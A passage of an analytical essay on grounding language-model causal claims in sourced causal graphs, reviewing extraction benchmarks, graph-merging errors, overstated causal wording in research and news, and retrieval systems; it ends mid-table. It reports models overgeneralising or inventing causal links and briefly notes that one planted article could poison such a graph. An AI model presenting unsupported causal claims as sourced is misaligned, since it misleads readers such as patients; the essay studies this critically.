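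Agreement between different programs is more informative. Bachman and colleagues found that when only Reach had extracted a statement, mentions beyond the second did little to show that it was correct. They also found that statements with many mentions were more reliable if other programs had extracted them too. But several programs can make the same error. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they had not found one protein phosphorylating another, and three programs recorded that it does.

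The same reasoning probably applies to language models. A single model may misread all forty articles in the same way, so adding a second model of a different kind would be a better check than giving the first model another article.

### How accurately models extract causal relations

The most demanding test so far, from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025), uses 292 whole academic papers, each centred on a causal loop diagram, a causal graph that allows feedback. Annotators transcribed the diagrams, which average 25 variables and 37 arrows. The researchers then removed the figures and any explicit references to the graph, and asked models to reconstruct it from only the number of variables and the remaining text, which averages about 40,000 characters.

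The language model DeepSeek v3.2 scored the results. Precision is the share of a model's output that is valid, and an arrow counts as valid if either the diagram or the text supports it. Recall is the share of the diagram that the model recovered, with more weight for the important parts. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are. The table shows five of the ten models. For the last column, the researchers gave the models the names of all the variables and scored the arrows by exact comparison with the diagram.

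| Model | Arrow precision | Arrow recall | Overall F1 | F1 with names given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.305 | 0.535 | 0.551 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.804 | 0.309 | 0.510 | 0.520 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.865 | 0.281 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.773 | 0.231 | 0.460 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.615 | 0.111 | 0.295 | 0.266 |

Saklad and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at causal reasoning, since they did little better when they didn't have to identify the variables. In one example, a paper about farming in China's Qinba Mountains calls land and climate "the fundamental conditions for agricultural production". DeepSeek R1 mentioned rainfall in its reasoning but left it out of its graph, and added an arrow from flexible loans to cash crops that isn't in the diagram.

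The low scores are at least partly due to the task, though. About 12% of the variables in the diagrams don't appear in the text, and F1 was around half as high for the papers that mentioned the fewest variables as for those that mentioned the most. The text also supports many arrows that aren't in the diagrams. Between 85% and 90% of the models' arrows had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched an arrow in the diagram. A model can therefore read a paper accurately and still draw a different graph from the one in the paper. Saklad and colleagues offer a case study with a human expert as evidence that the task is feasible, but a single case study doesn't show how closely two experts would agree.

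For grounding, the 10% to 15% of arrows with no support in the text matter more. If CausalWorld had the same error rate, between 134 and 201 of its 1,337 relations would be fabricated. The true rate in these tests may be higher, because even a weak match with the text counted as support. Under 1.1% of the arrows that matched were reversed. The low recall also matters, because a missing arrow can distort a counterfactual as much as an invented one. The tests used models from late 2025 or earlier, and current models are considerably stronger, so they may well score higher.

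Short texts can be hard too. For *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked causes and effects in 30,000 short passages from medical abstracts, 13% of which contained a causal relation. The best language model given only a prompt, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.41 at detecting those passages. It found 64% of them, but 70% of the passages it flagged contained no causal relation according to the annotators. PubMedBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on half of the corpus, scored 0.74. The best language model scored 0.68 at extracting causes and effects from passages known to contain them. The researchers tested only open models, none of them close to the current frontier. They also removed every passage with a number in it, so the results don't measure how well models handle claims like "crude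 oil fell 6%".

Better models may not raise such scores much, because people disagree about the answers. The annotators gave the same verdict on 90% of the passages, but most passages are plainly not causal, and after correction for chance their agreement was only 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some agreed labels are also surprising. One abstract reports that a fertility examination is well tolerated and that the researchers therefore support its use. The corpus labels this as cause and effect, but it is a reason for a recommendation, and an arrow for it would not be useful in a causal graph of fertility. Hagen and colleagues treat a similar case as an error. Their system read the title "Ultraslow earthquake indicates deep crustal movement" as a claim that the earthquake caused the movement, when the earthquake is only evidence of it.

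Their November 2026 system uses small specialised models and does well on the parts of the task where the answer is clearest. It scored 85% to 87% at detecting causal text. It scored 89% to 97% at classifying the relation between two events that annotators had already marked, but 70% to 73% at finding the events itself, so the quality of the finished graph is lower than you would expect from the classification scores.

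### Links that no document states

A graph can be wrong even if every extraction is right. Before a system can merge variables from different articles, it has to reword them so they make sense outside their original sentences, and this can change their meaning. Hagen and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on 50 phrases. When annotators judged which versions best preserved the meaning, the original wording scored 0.82, a rule-based rewrite scored 0.57 and a language model's rewrite scored 0.04. These scores measure preferences on phrases where the methods disagreed, not the share of rewrites that were correct. But the language model did make some serious errors, such as turning a title about dogs learning to detect cancer by sniffing urine into a statement about dogs sniffing out explosives. Causal Cartographer's agent also writes its own variable definitions, which exposes it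 to the same risk.

Merging then creates chains. CauseNet treats two concepts as the same if their names match, ignoring capital letters. One of the resulting chains runs

lightning → fire → damage → cancer

and each of its arrows makes sense separately. Lightning starts fires, and fires do damage. Damage can also cause cancer, but presumably the pages that make this claim mean damage to cells and not to buildings. No page claims that lightning causes cancer. Heindorf and colleagues point out that merging creates paths that none of the individual sources claimed, and the lightning chain is among their examples of paths with strong support. The support belongs to the separate arrows, so it reveals nothing about whether they fit together.

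Ordinary extraction errors also add up along a chain. If each arrow has an 83% chance of being extracted correctly and errors are independent, a chain of three arrows has a 57% chance of having no extraction errors.

Matching by meaning, as Causal Cartographer does, might distinguish the two kinds of damage, but it can confuse closely related things. Saklad and colleagues found that automatic correction of variable names tended to merge GDP with GNP, two different measures of a country's income. Abbreviations can also be misread. Several of the programs that feed INDRA always interpret "ER" the same way, for example as the oestrogen receptor, even in a paper about the endoplasmic reticulum or an emergency room. INDRA corrects this with models that use the surrounding text.

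The order of the articles can also affect the result, because the agent compares each new variable with the nodes that exist at that moment. Suppose one article reports that weak demand for fuel forced a refinery to close, and the fuel in question is petrol for cars. The agent creates a node called "fuel demand". Next comes the article about travel restrictions and jet fuel. The closest existing node is "fuel demand", so the agent may well reuse it, and the graph now contains the chain

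travel restrictions → fuel demand → refinery closure

although neither article connects the restrictions with the refinery. If the agent had first read a third article that discussed petrol and jet fuel separately, it would have had a node for each, and the chain might never have formed. A simple test would be to run the agent several times with the articles in a different order and distrust any path that appears in only some of the graphs.

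Places and dates raise a similar problem. Gendron and colleagues deliberately treat demand for biofuel in different countries, or in one country at different times, as values of a single variable so that they can compare worlds. But the arrows then apply to all of those countries and times, including ones where no article reported the link. Merging variables this way may also explain some of the 149 cycles. Suppose a low oil price in March leads producers to cut output, and the cut raises the price in May. This becomes a loop only if the two prices share a node. The three-step calculation from the airline example works out causes before effects, so it can't start on a loop until somebody decides where to break it. But not every cycle is a mistake, since feedback is common in economic systems. In the collection of papers with causal loop diagrams, 90% of the graphs that experts drew contain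 at least one cycle.

Instead of merging variables, one can keep them separate and record that one is a special case of another, as jet fuel demand is of fuel demand. Hagen and colleagues do this, which lets them keep "fire causes smoke" alongside the exception that a methane fire doesn't. The method also produces errors, such as their hierarchy's classification of killing mosquitoes as a form of insect fighting, and therefore as a blood sport.

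CausalWorld gives each document its own world, so a reader can look for chains that span documents by checking whether any single world has values for every variable in the chain. If none does, as with the restrictions and the refinery, the chain comes from combining documents in the graph. Even if one world has all the values, the reader still has to read the article, because it may mention all the variables without connecting them.

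## When a source supports a causal claim

The proposal also depends on its second premise, that the source is right, because even a perfect extractor reproduces its sources' mistakes. This is a strong assumption for causal claims.

Suppose a woman of 70 asks a model about hormone therapy, and it answers that taking oestrogen after the menopause prevents heart disease. It cites an (invented) newspaper article about the Nurses' Health Study, a large study of American nurses in which those who took oestrogen had less heart disease. According to the news site Silicon Canals, randomised trials later found the opposite, with benefits only for younger women. The table lists four degrees to which the article could support the model's claim, and each row requires everything in the rows above it.

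| Condition | Question for the reader | The oestrogen claim |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such an article? | Yes |
| Content | Does the article contain the claim? | Yes, if it states that oestrogen protects the heart. No, if it states only that women on oestrogen had less heart disease |
| Evidence | Does the evidence behind the article justify a causal reading? | No. Women who take hormones may be healthier or richer to begin with |
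| Fit | Does that causal reading apply to the case in question? | No. Even the benefits that the trials did find were limited to younger women |

The most notorious failures are citations of sources that don't exist. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge sanctioned them. These failures are also the easiest to catch, because a search is enough. Checking that a source says what is claimed takes longer, since somebody has to read the article, but a stored passage makes it fairly quick. Neither check would catch the problem with the oestrogen claim.

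Even excellent evidence may not fit the claim a model uses it to support. If the article had described a large trial in which oestrogen lowered the risk for women in their fifties, the model's answer would still mislead a woman of 70.

### Correlations in causal words

A careful reporter is a good enough source for most facts. One who writes that Malaysia's stock index closed at 1,280.63, for example, has looked up the number. But a reporter can't look up a cause, and so can get every observation right and still be wrong about the causal link. In the earlier airline example, a reporter who compared average revenue in weeks with and without travel restrictions might write that restrictions cost the airline 52 million dollars a week. A reader who checked both averages would find no error, even though the true effect is 40 million and the outbreaks account for the rest.

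*Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* compared correlational estimates of how wording affects readers with the results of two large sets of field experiments, 7,797 on headlines at Upworthy and 153,787 across 398 news outlets. The correlational estimates were wrong in directions that were hard to foresee, which suggests that readers can't correct for such errors simply by discounting causal claims by some amount.

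Researchers often describe correlations in causal language. Isch, Dörr and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026; abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, 2026) analysed 194,631 social science articles that relied on cross-sectional data, meaning a single snapshot with no random assignment, which can rarely establish a cause. Causal language appeared in the titles or abstracts of 46% of the articles, and the annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. The language classifier used to code the articles probably missed some causal wording, according to Silicon Canals. But when two of the researchers read a sample from prestigious venues, only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional, so some of the others may have had better grounds for their wording.

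In health research, a language classifier found direct causal language in about 32% of some 38,000 observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatments, according to *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024). Some of those claims were presumably justified, since careful methods can sometimes establish a cause without an experiment. But Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, analysed 81,132 such studies and found that causal wording was more common among less experienced authors, smaller teams and authors from certain countries. Causal wording is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

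Cautious wording doesn't fully solve this, because readers tend to infer causation anyway. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, asked reviewers to rate how strongly the linking words in abstracts implied causation, and more than half of the reviewers read at least some causation into the word "association". CauseNet's extraction of causal links from "associated with" therefore looks more like a common human reading than a software error.

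Press releases and news stories add more overstatement. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* analyzed 462 press releases from UK universities and found that 33% exaggerated causal claims. Of the news stories based on exaggerated releases, 81% were also exaggerated, while 82% of those based on accurate releases were accurate. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* found nearly the same pattern for releases from leading scientific journals. Overall, 38% of news stories about correlational studies used stronger causal wording than the journal article.

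These figures are also correlations. A scientist who oversells a result might do so to both the press office and journalists. *Claims of causality in health news* reports an experiment on part of the question. For randomly chosen releases, researchers suggested that the press office include a statement about what the study design could establish. Such statements appeared in 15% of the news stories based on those releases and 10% of those based on other releases, a difference that could be due to chance. News stories almost never included a caveat that was missing from the release. CausalWorld's source documents are all news, so a grounding system of that kind starts from material that has often already lost its caveats.

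### What models add

Isch and colleagues also tested how people and models summarise this research. They showed 28 real abstracts, in one of four versions, to American adults with at least a bachelor's degree and asked for a summary. They then gave the same material to GPT-4.1. The table shows the share of summaries that made a causal claim, as reported in Silicon Canals' account of the paper.

| Version of the abstract | People | GPT-4.1 |
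|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Rewritten without causal wording | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| Original, plus a note that the design can't establish causes | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, plus the note and "AI" feedback on the problem | 59.4% | 30.3% |

GPT-4.1 turned nearly nine in ten purely correlational abstracts into causal claims, so it would often fail on content as well as evidence. But the note about study design reduced this error far more in the model than in people, for whom the reduction wasn't statistically significant.

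The prompt also affects how often models make unhedged causal claims. In a follow-up with five models, the newest of them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, every model made such claims at a higher rate than the abstracts did when asked for plain language or for real-world significance. Asking for caution lowered the average rate to 5%, although it didn't help GPT-4.1. Most users want plain language, so typical use probably falls among the worse conditions.

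A related fault is claiming more than the source supports. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to find conclusions that had become broader. For example, "the women in the trial had fewer heart attacks" might become "oestrogen protects the heart", which drops the past tense and the reference to particular women. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models did so least and didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for experts' summaries of the same medical articles. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that this is possibly because models interpret statements like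 "oestrogen protects the heart" more broadly than the scientists who write them may intend.

When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. This seems to conflict with the success of the caution prompt. Their models were different and mostly older, but the instructions also differed, and a general request for accuracy doesn't specify which mistake to avoid.

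Audits of whether models' sources support their statements rarely separate causal claims from other kinds. One audit of news summaries, which Peters and Chin-Yee cite, found misrepresentations in 15% of those from GPT models, 17% from Perplexity, 27% from Copilot and 34% from Gemini. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) describes an audit of chatbots' answers to medical questions and the references they gave, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. The figure in the title is for the answers as a whole, not the citations alone. For causal claims specifically, the closest figure still comes from Saklad and colleagues, who found no textual support for 10% to 15% of the causal links that models extracted from academic papers. They did not check whether the papers' own evidence justified the links.

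### Warrant

In the older legal term, a source gives warrant for a claim if it provides good reason to believe the claim, beyond merely stating it. A claim lacks warrant if it doesn't follow from the source, even when the citation is accurate. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* that evaluators should measure warrant instead of only checking for invented cases.

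In the main example, a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule exists and does give 30 days to appeal, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong.

Taranukhin and Shwartz define warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The relation holds if

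- the authority exists,
- it supports the claim,
- it applies in that context,
- it is current on the relevant date, and
- it has the status that the model gives it, so that a dissenting opinion, for instance, doesn't appear as binding law.

Annotators also record how well the authority supports the claim. The 30-day rule gets the label "partial" because it supports a narrower claim about ordinary civil cases. Other labels cover unsettled law and sources that contradict the claim, discuss the topic without addressing the claim, or belong to the wrong jurisdiction or period.

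In a pilot, the researchers wrote three answers to each of six legal questions. One answer applied the usual rule, one refused to help, and one claimed only what the law supported and stated the conditions. All 18 answers passed the checks that their sources existed and were relevant, but five of the six that applied the usual rule failed the full test. The refusals passed the full test because they claimed almost nothing, but they failed a separate test of whether the response was appropriate, since a useful answer was available each time. The pilot shows that the labels can distinguish a relevant citation from a good one. It doesn't show how often models fail, because the researchers wrote the answers themselves and designed the questions to provoke these failures.

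Checking is slow but feasible. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark with 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claims and authorities would take 125 to 250 expert hours, or 2.5 to 10 minutes per pair. At that pace, checking all 1,337 relations in CausalWorld would take roughly 55 to 220 hours. Causal claims would probably take longer, since the checker would often have to find the study behind a news story first.

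The two fields also differ in what a document can settle. If the court rule in force gives 60 days, the deadline is 60 days, but whether oestrogen protects the heart doesn't depend on what any document says. So the status of a legal source depends largely on who issued it, while the status of a causal source has to depend on how the researchers reached their conclusion. A warrant record for causal claims would therefore need a field that the legal one lacks, for the study design and the alternative explanations that it rules out.

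### Recording a claim as a claim

People who evaluate aid and social programmes use another method that avoids vouching for their sources, called causal mapping. They interview people about what has changed in their lives and why, and draw an arrow for each causal claim, labelled with the person who made it. If 12 of 40 farmers attribute better harvests to a training course, the map contains 12 arrows from the course to the harvests, each with a speaker and a quotation. An arrow means that somebody made the claim, as in the graph of Reddit titles that Hagen and colleagues built.

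Whether the course worked is a separate question, and the evaluator has to argue for an answer. Perhaps it rained more that year, or the farmers praised the course because they hoped it would continue. Keeping the two questions apart helps prevent a well-documented opinion from being mistaken for a fact. But nobody can compute a counterfactual from such a map. A structural causal model needs a rule that twelve farmers' opinions don't supply, and to get one, somebody has to decide which claims to believe.

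### When the traced claim is false

Causal Cartographer skips that decision and gives equal importance to all causal relations. Gendron and colleagues acknowledge that a small amount of adversarial data could therefore have a large effect on the graph and on later predictions, and they advise against using the method on potentially unreliable sources. A single planted article is enough to add an arrow, and an arrow into a well-connected variable such as the price of crude oil could affect the answers to many questions. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because the overstated abstracts came from academic journals, which most people would consider reliable.

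Provenance might even make a false claim look more credible, because a link to a newspaper suggests that somebody has checked it. Following the link doesn't necessarily help. The reader of the oestrogen answer would find a real article that contains the claim, and might come away more convinced.

Whether this does more harm than good depends on how many readers examine the evidence and not only the citation. With made-up numbers, suppose that 50 in 100 readers believe a false claim without a citation and 60 in 100 believe it with one. The citation then leaves fewer believers only if more than one in six of those 60 look into the evidence and reject the claim. That seems optimistic for ordinary chatbot users, though perhaps not for analysts whose job is to check. The experiment by Isch and colleagues isn't encouraging. After reading an explicit note that the study couldn't establish causes,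 participants became less likely to agree that it had provided causal evidence, but on average they still agreed.

One reply is to grade sources by study design, with randomised trials above observational studies and both above unsupported assertions. This works well for oestrogen, where the trials would outrank the Nurses' Health Study. The grade could go in the optional field that Causal Cartographer's format already has for confidence in each relation. Even if many readers ignored the grade, it would probably help the model that writes the answer, since the note about study design cut the number of causal summaries GPT-4.1 wrote by more than half.

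Models can do some of the grading. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about papers on microbes and cancer without inventing or distorting anything, although the larger models left out more than the smaller ones. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), James, Xiao and colleagues trained a system that finds the evidence for a claim within the same paper and scores how far the claim goes beyond it. Such a score could catch an abstract that makes a causal claim when the results show only a correlation, but it couldn't catch a flaw in the results themselves.

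The evidence for using journal rank as a shortcut is mixed. Wang and Yu found less causal language in higher-ranked health journals, whereas Isch and colleagues found more of it in social science journals above the median rank (54.4% of abstracts) than below it (43.3%). Grading sources by study design would not help much in a collection like CausalWorld's, because researchers don't run randomised trials of events such as oil embargoes, so nearly every arrow would get the same low grade.

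Whether a claim in ten articles is safer than a claim in one depends on where the articles got it. Suppose a news agency reports that travel restrictions cut demand for jet fuel. Before the report, a reader gives this claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the agency would publish such a report with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false, the report doubles the odds to 1 to 2, and the reader should now give the claim a 33% chance.

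If ten reporters had investigated separately, each with the same reliability, their reports would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The odds would become 256 to 1, or 99.6%. But suppose nine newspapers simply reprint the agency's report, and let r be the chance that they do so once it is out. They can't tell whether it is true, so r is the same either way, and the ten articles together multiply the odds by

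(0.6 × r) / (0.3 × r) = 2

The r cancels, so the reader's probability should still be 33%. A system that counts each document as separate evidence would put it at 99.6%, although the only evidence is one phone call by one reporter.

Academic sources have the same problem. *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* and *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* both report that 34% of widely shared health studies and 48% of the media articles about them used language too strong for their evidence. Both took the figures from a single review of 50 studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

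A system should count the original sources of a claim rather than the documents that repeat it. It can find those sources by following citations back and looking for shared wording or quotations. Even separate sources can share an error. Ten teams could each study a different group of women and find less heart disease among those on oestrogen, and all ten could be wrong to credit the oestrogen if healthier women in every group are more likely to take it. Two studies with different weaknesses are therefore better evidence than several with the same weakness.

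The remaining option is to show readers the contradictory sources and let them judge. If the answer about oestrogen had shown the trials beside the newspaper article, the woman would at least have known that the claim was disputed. This works only if the collection contains the other side, and a planted falsehood may be too new or obscure for anyone to have rebutted. Showing both sides can also make a settled question look open, for example if a graph gives one arrow to the claim in CauseNet that vaccines cause autism and one to the research that found no such link.

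A causal graph is also badly suited to recording disagreement. It leaves out the arrow from A to B both when A is reported not to cause B and when no document mentions the two together. An extractor that stores only positive links would find no arrow to add from the trials and would leave the arrow from the old newspaper article in place. To show the contradiction, the graph would need an explicit record that the link was tested and rejected in a source.

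## Whether grounding reduces fabricated causal claims

The proposal's third premise is that a model given sourced causal relations will build its answer from them, and so make fewer causal claims that its evidence doesn't contain. Several research groups have built systems on roughly this idea, and all report improvements. But they measured quite different things, so this section describes what a good test would look like before turning to their results.

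### The experiment that would settle it

Take one model, one set of questions and one collection of articles, and draw a causal graph from the articles. The model answers every question twice. It has the articles and the graph both times, but only once does each arrow come with the passage that supports it. People who don't know which answers are which then split them into causal claims and look for each claim in the articles. The score is

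fabrication rate = causal claims that the articles don't contain / all causal claims in the answers

and the premise predicts a lower rate when the arrows have sources. The checkers would also have to count how many of the relevant links each answer includes, to catch answers that claim very little.

Two more conditions, one with the articles but no graph and one with only the question, would help separate the effect of the documents from the effect of arranging them as a graph. The checkers should compare every answer with the same articles, even the answers that the model wrote from memory. A true claim from memory then counts as fabricated if the articles lack it, so the question-only condition is almost guaranteed to score badly, and doing better than it is only weak evidence that grounding reduces fabrication.

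This would be a manageable project. If sources cut the fabrication rate from 10% to 5%, each condition would need about 435 causal claims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, or somewhat more because errors tend to cluster within answers. The 10% is the low end of what Saklad and colleagues found for extracted arrows. At the 2.5 to 10 minutes per claim that Taranukhin and Shwartz estimated for legal claims, checking both conditions would take 36 to 145 hours. A stronger model that fabricates less would need a larger test, with about 2,300 claims per condition to detect a fall from 2% to 1%.

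None of the studies below ran this experiment, but some come closer than others.

### From the documents to the answer

Retrieval-augmented generation fetches relevant documents or graph fragments and gives them to a model before it answers. The basic version splits documents into passages and fetches those closest in meaning to the question. *CausalRAG* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that this misses passages that are causally relevant but use different words. Its example is diapers and beer, which is an odd choice because the pair is best known as a correlation in shopping baskets.

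Their system works in five steps. One of their test questions asks how a salesperson's influence tactics affect the chance of winning a contract.

1. Build a graph. Before anyone asks a question, a language model reads the documents and extracts concepts, which become nodes, and relationships between them.
2. Find nodes near the question. The system compares embeddings and picks the three closest nodes, such as "influence tactics".
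3. Follow the connections. It collects everything within three steps of those nodes. This can bring in "buyer attention", which the question doesn't mention.
4. Summarise the causal part. A model picks out the causal paths from this material and writes a report on them. Here the path is influence tactics → buyer attention → contract award.
5. Answer. The model receives the report and the question, with an instruction not to make anything up.

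Despite the system's name, the graph in step 1 contains relationships of every kind, and the model decides which are causal only in step 4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on its internal knowledge to do so. In step 5 the model works from the report rather than the documents, so any link it invented in step 4 now looks like evidence.

*CDF-RAG* (Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) also depends on the model's memory, but does so when it builds its causal graph. A classifier first finds pairs of causes and effects in text. GPT-4 then judges each pair from its own knowledge, and may reject it, reword it or reverse its direction. For example, if an article reports that full hospitals led a government to close the border, but GPT-4 finds it more plausible that closing the border filled the hospitals, the graph records GPT-4's version. This may well make the graph more accurate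 on average, but the links that GPT-4 reverses no longer have a source.

*CC-RAG* (Parekh, Jiang and Han, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract both stated and implied causal links from a text. It then follows chains of these links forwards from a cause or backwards from an effect, and a model picks the chain that best answers the question.

In *CausalRAG2*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) divide a large graph into clusters and ask a model whether the summaries of two clusters suggest a causal connection. The resulting links, which they call causal gates, let a search jump between distant parts of the graph. A gate has no direction, and it depends on the model's judgement of two model-written summaries. The paper uses "causal" for any logical dependency or sequence of events that a text describes, which is much looser than what an arrow means in a structural causal model.

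All four graphs can therefore contain causal links that no document states. The decisive experiment would vary only whether the links came with a source, and none of the four studies varied this.

### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues tested CausalRAG on academic papers. A language model wrote five questions about each paper, GPT-4o-mini answered them, and a language model scored the answers using a toolkit called Ragas. CausalRAG's answers scored 78.0 out of 100 for support by the documents, compared with 67.4 for HippoRAG2, whose graph isn't specifically causal. An unsupported causal claim would lower this score, but so would any other unsupported statement, and the paper doesn't separate the two. Ragas also normally checks an answer against whatever the system retrieved. If that was the report from step 4, a link that the model invented in the report would count as support for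 the same link in the answer.

CausalRAG also scored 92.9 for context precision, the share of retrieved material that is relevant. In the paper, "relevant" means "causally related to the query", which favours a system that filters for causal relations. CausalRAG also had the best results at all three text lengths in a follow-up test, but that test used a single question about a single paper, as Bansal and Agarwal (2026) point out in their survey, *Beyond the Parameters*.

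CDF-RAG's tests are larger, with about 2,200 questions from four benchmarks, and they do include a hallucination rate, which is the share of answers that a language model flagged as hallucinated. An answer with one doubtful detail therefore counts the same as one with five invented causes. With GPT-4, the rate was between 4% and 7% depending on the benchmark, compared with 11% to 14% for the best of five other retrieval methods. CDF-RAG's last stage also uses a language model to check for hallucinations, so its low rate may partly reflect agreement between two similar checks. Khatibi and colleagues also built the causal graph from the benchmarks that supplied the questions, so it may contain some of the answers.

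The system calculates something closer to a fabrication rate internally. If Y is the set of claims in an answer and K is the retrieved knowledge, its hallucination score is

S = 1 − |K ∩ Y| / |Y|

which is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved material doesn't contain. Restricted to causal claims, this would be nearly the right measure, but the system uses it only to decide when to rewrite an answer. A separate "causal consistency" score gives the share of the retrieved causal links that the answer preserves. That can't detect invention, since an answer that repeats all five retrieved links and adds five made-up ones gets full marks.

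CC-RAG's evaluation didn't measure fabrication. Parekh and colleagues asked 18 questions about 20 documents on Bitcoin prices and 25 questions about 20 documents on Gaucher disease, a rare inherited illness. One of their three automatic scores measures how similar an answer's causal chain is to one the researchers took from the literature. CC-RAG scored 0.90 on Bitcoin and 0.88 on Gaucher disease, while plain retrieval scored 0.73 and 0.77. The other two scores reward conciseness and varied vocabulary. Human reviewers preferred CC-RAG's answer on 23 of the 43 questions and plain retrieval's on 11. A panel of four language models voted for CC-RAG by 29 to 3.

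One of the paper's own examples shows why similarity and preference are poor substitutes. The source is an abstract about a fast-developing form of type 1 diabetes, and the question is how susceptibility genes ultimately affect the timely treatment of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication. With a causal graph that people had drawn from the abstract, a model replied that the evidence was insufficient. CC-RAG found a chain:

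susceptibility genes → the disease → diagnosis → timely treatment

The system concluded that the genes do affect timely treatment. Parekh and colleagues present this as a success, but the claim is not in the abstract. The disease creates a need for diagnosis, and early diagnosis helps with treatment, but neither fact implies that the genes make anyone's treatment more or less timely. In the decisive experiment, this conclusion would count as a fabricated causal claim, and the refusal would be the better answer. CauseNet's chain from lightning to cancer has the same fault, but in the gene example a system also gave the chain to a user as its answer.

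*A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery* (Sng, Zhang and Mueller, 2024), the study that compared retrieval with debate, defines "hallucination" in yet another way. It used a causal graph of 18 links between nine variables related to life expectancy. Models rated ten statements about each link, such as "changing A causes a change in B" or "higher A causes lower B", and a hallucination was counted when the general ratings contradicted the specific ones. Across six models, the ratings were contradictory for an average of 50% of the links.

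After the researchers gave the models a text to retrieve from, the average fell to 13.9%. But they had written the text themselves, and it stated the answer for each causal link, for example that the number of primary care doctors strongly affects life expectancy. The result shows that models become more consistent when they are given the answer. A text that reversed the direction of every link might have made them equally consistent.

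In the debates, two models argued for opposite directions of a link and a third gave the final ratings. The average rate of self-contradiction was 12.5%, and Sng and colleagues conclude that debate is about as good as retrieval. But the 13.9% average for retrieval includes weak models, while only the three strongest of the six took part in the debates. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two arbiters, each contradicted themselves on 5 of the 18 links when working alone, on 1 with retrieval, and on 1 to 3 when arbitrating a debate. So retrieval did at least as well as debate for the same models, though the differences are tiny. Sng and colleagues acknowledge that consistent ratings may not be accurate.

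Only one of these studies had people look for fabricated content. In *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening*, Ngo and Rahgozar (2026) built an agent on GPT-5-mini that must retrieve evidence before it answers and draws a causal diagram from what it finds. They gave it 234 abstracts on exercise and dementia and asked it ten questions. Assessors found no hallucinations in its answers and one in those the same model gave without documents. Ngo and Rahgozar conclude that grounding in evidence eliminates hallucinations.

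Ten questions are too few to support that conclusion. If both systems fabricated something in 10% of their answers, the agent would still answer all ten questions without a fabrication about 35% of the time. The comparison also favors the agent, because one question asked for the sample size of "the 36-week study", which a model without the abstracts could hardly answer. That model failed completely on five of the ten questions. Few of the questions were about causes, and several asked for a number or the name of a test, so even a much larger set of similar questions would reveal little about causal claims.

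### How much the causal part adds

A system that retrieves from a causal graph differs from a plain model in several ways, any of which could explain a better score. Wang and colleagues didn't test CausalRAG without its causal step. Its average score rose from 0.534 to 0.824 when it started from five nodes instead of one and followed connections for five steps instead of one, so the amount of retrieved material matters. The comparison with other systems gave each system the same number of starting items, but not necessarily the same total amount of text.

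Khatibi and colleagues added the components of CDF-RAG to plain retrieval one at a time.

| System | Answers flagged as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 18% |
| + rewriting the question | 14% |
| + causal graph | 12% |
| + rewriting the retrieved material | 8% |
| + correcting hallucinations | 7% |

The causal graph accounts for 2 of the 11 points. The last row matches GPT-4's result on AdversarialQA, a benchmark of deliberately difficult reading questions. If that benchmark supplied a quarter of the 2,200 questions, 2 points is about 11 answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rewriting the question and rewriting the retrieved material each contributed twice as much, and neither requires a causal graph.

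The medical study contains a similar comparison, because its agent retrieves information with LightRAG, an existing system whose graph contains relationships of all kinds. LightRAG alone scored 94 out of 100 for accuracy, also without any hallucinations. The agent scored 95, and its answers were two to three times as long.

*CausalRAG2* has the best-controlled test. Wang and colleagues used 500 questions about computer science papers and replaced the causal gates with either the same number of random links or links between clusters of similar meaning. They also tried keeping the causal gates and adding random links, and removing some of the gates. In the table, F1 measures the overlap in words with a reference answer, context recall is the share of the necessary text that the system found, and relevancy is a model's rating of how well the answer addresses the question.

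| Links between clusters | F1 | Context recall | Relevancy |
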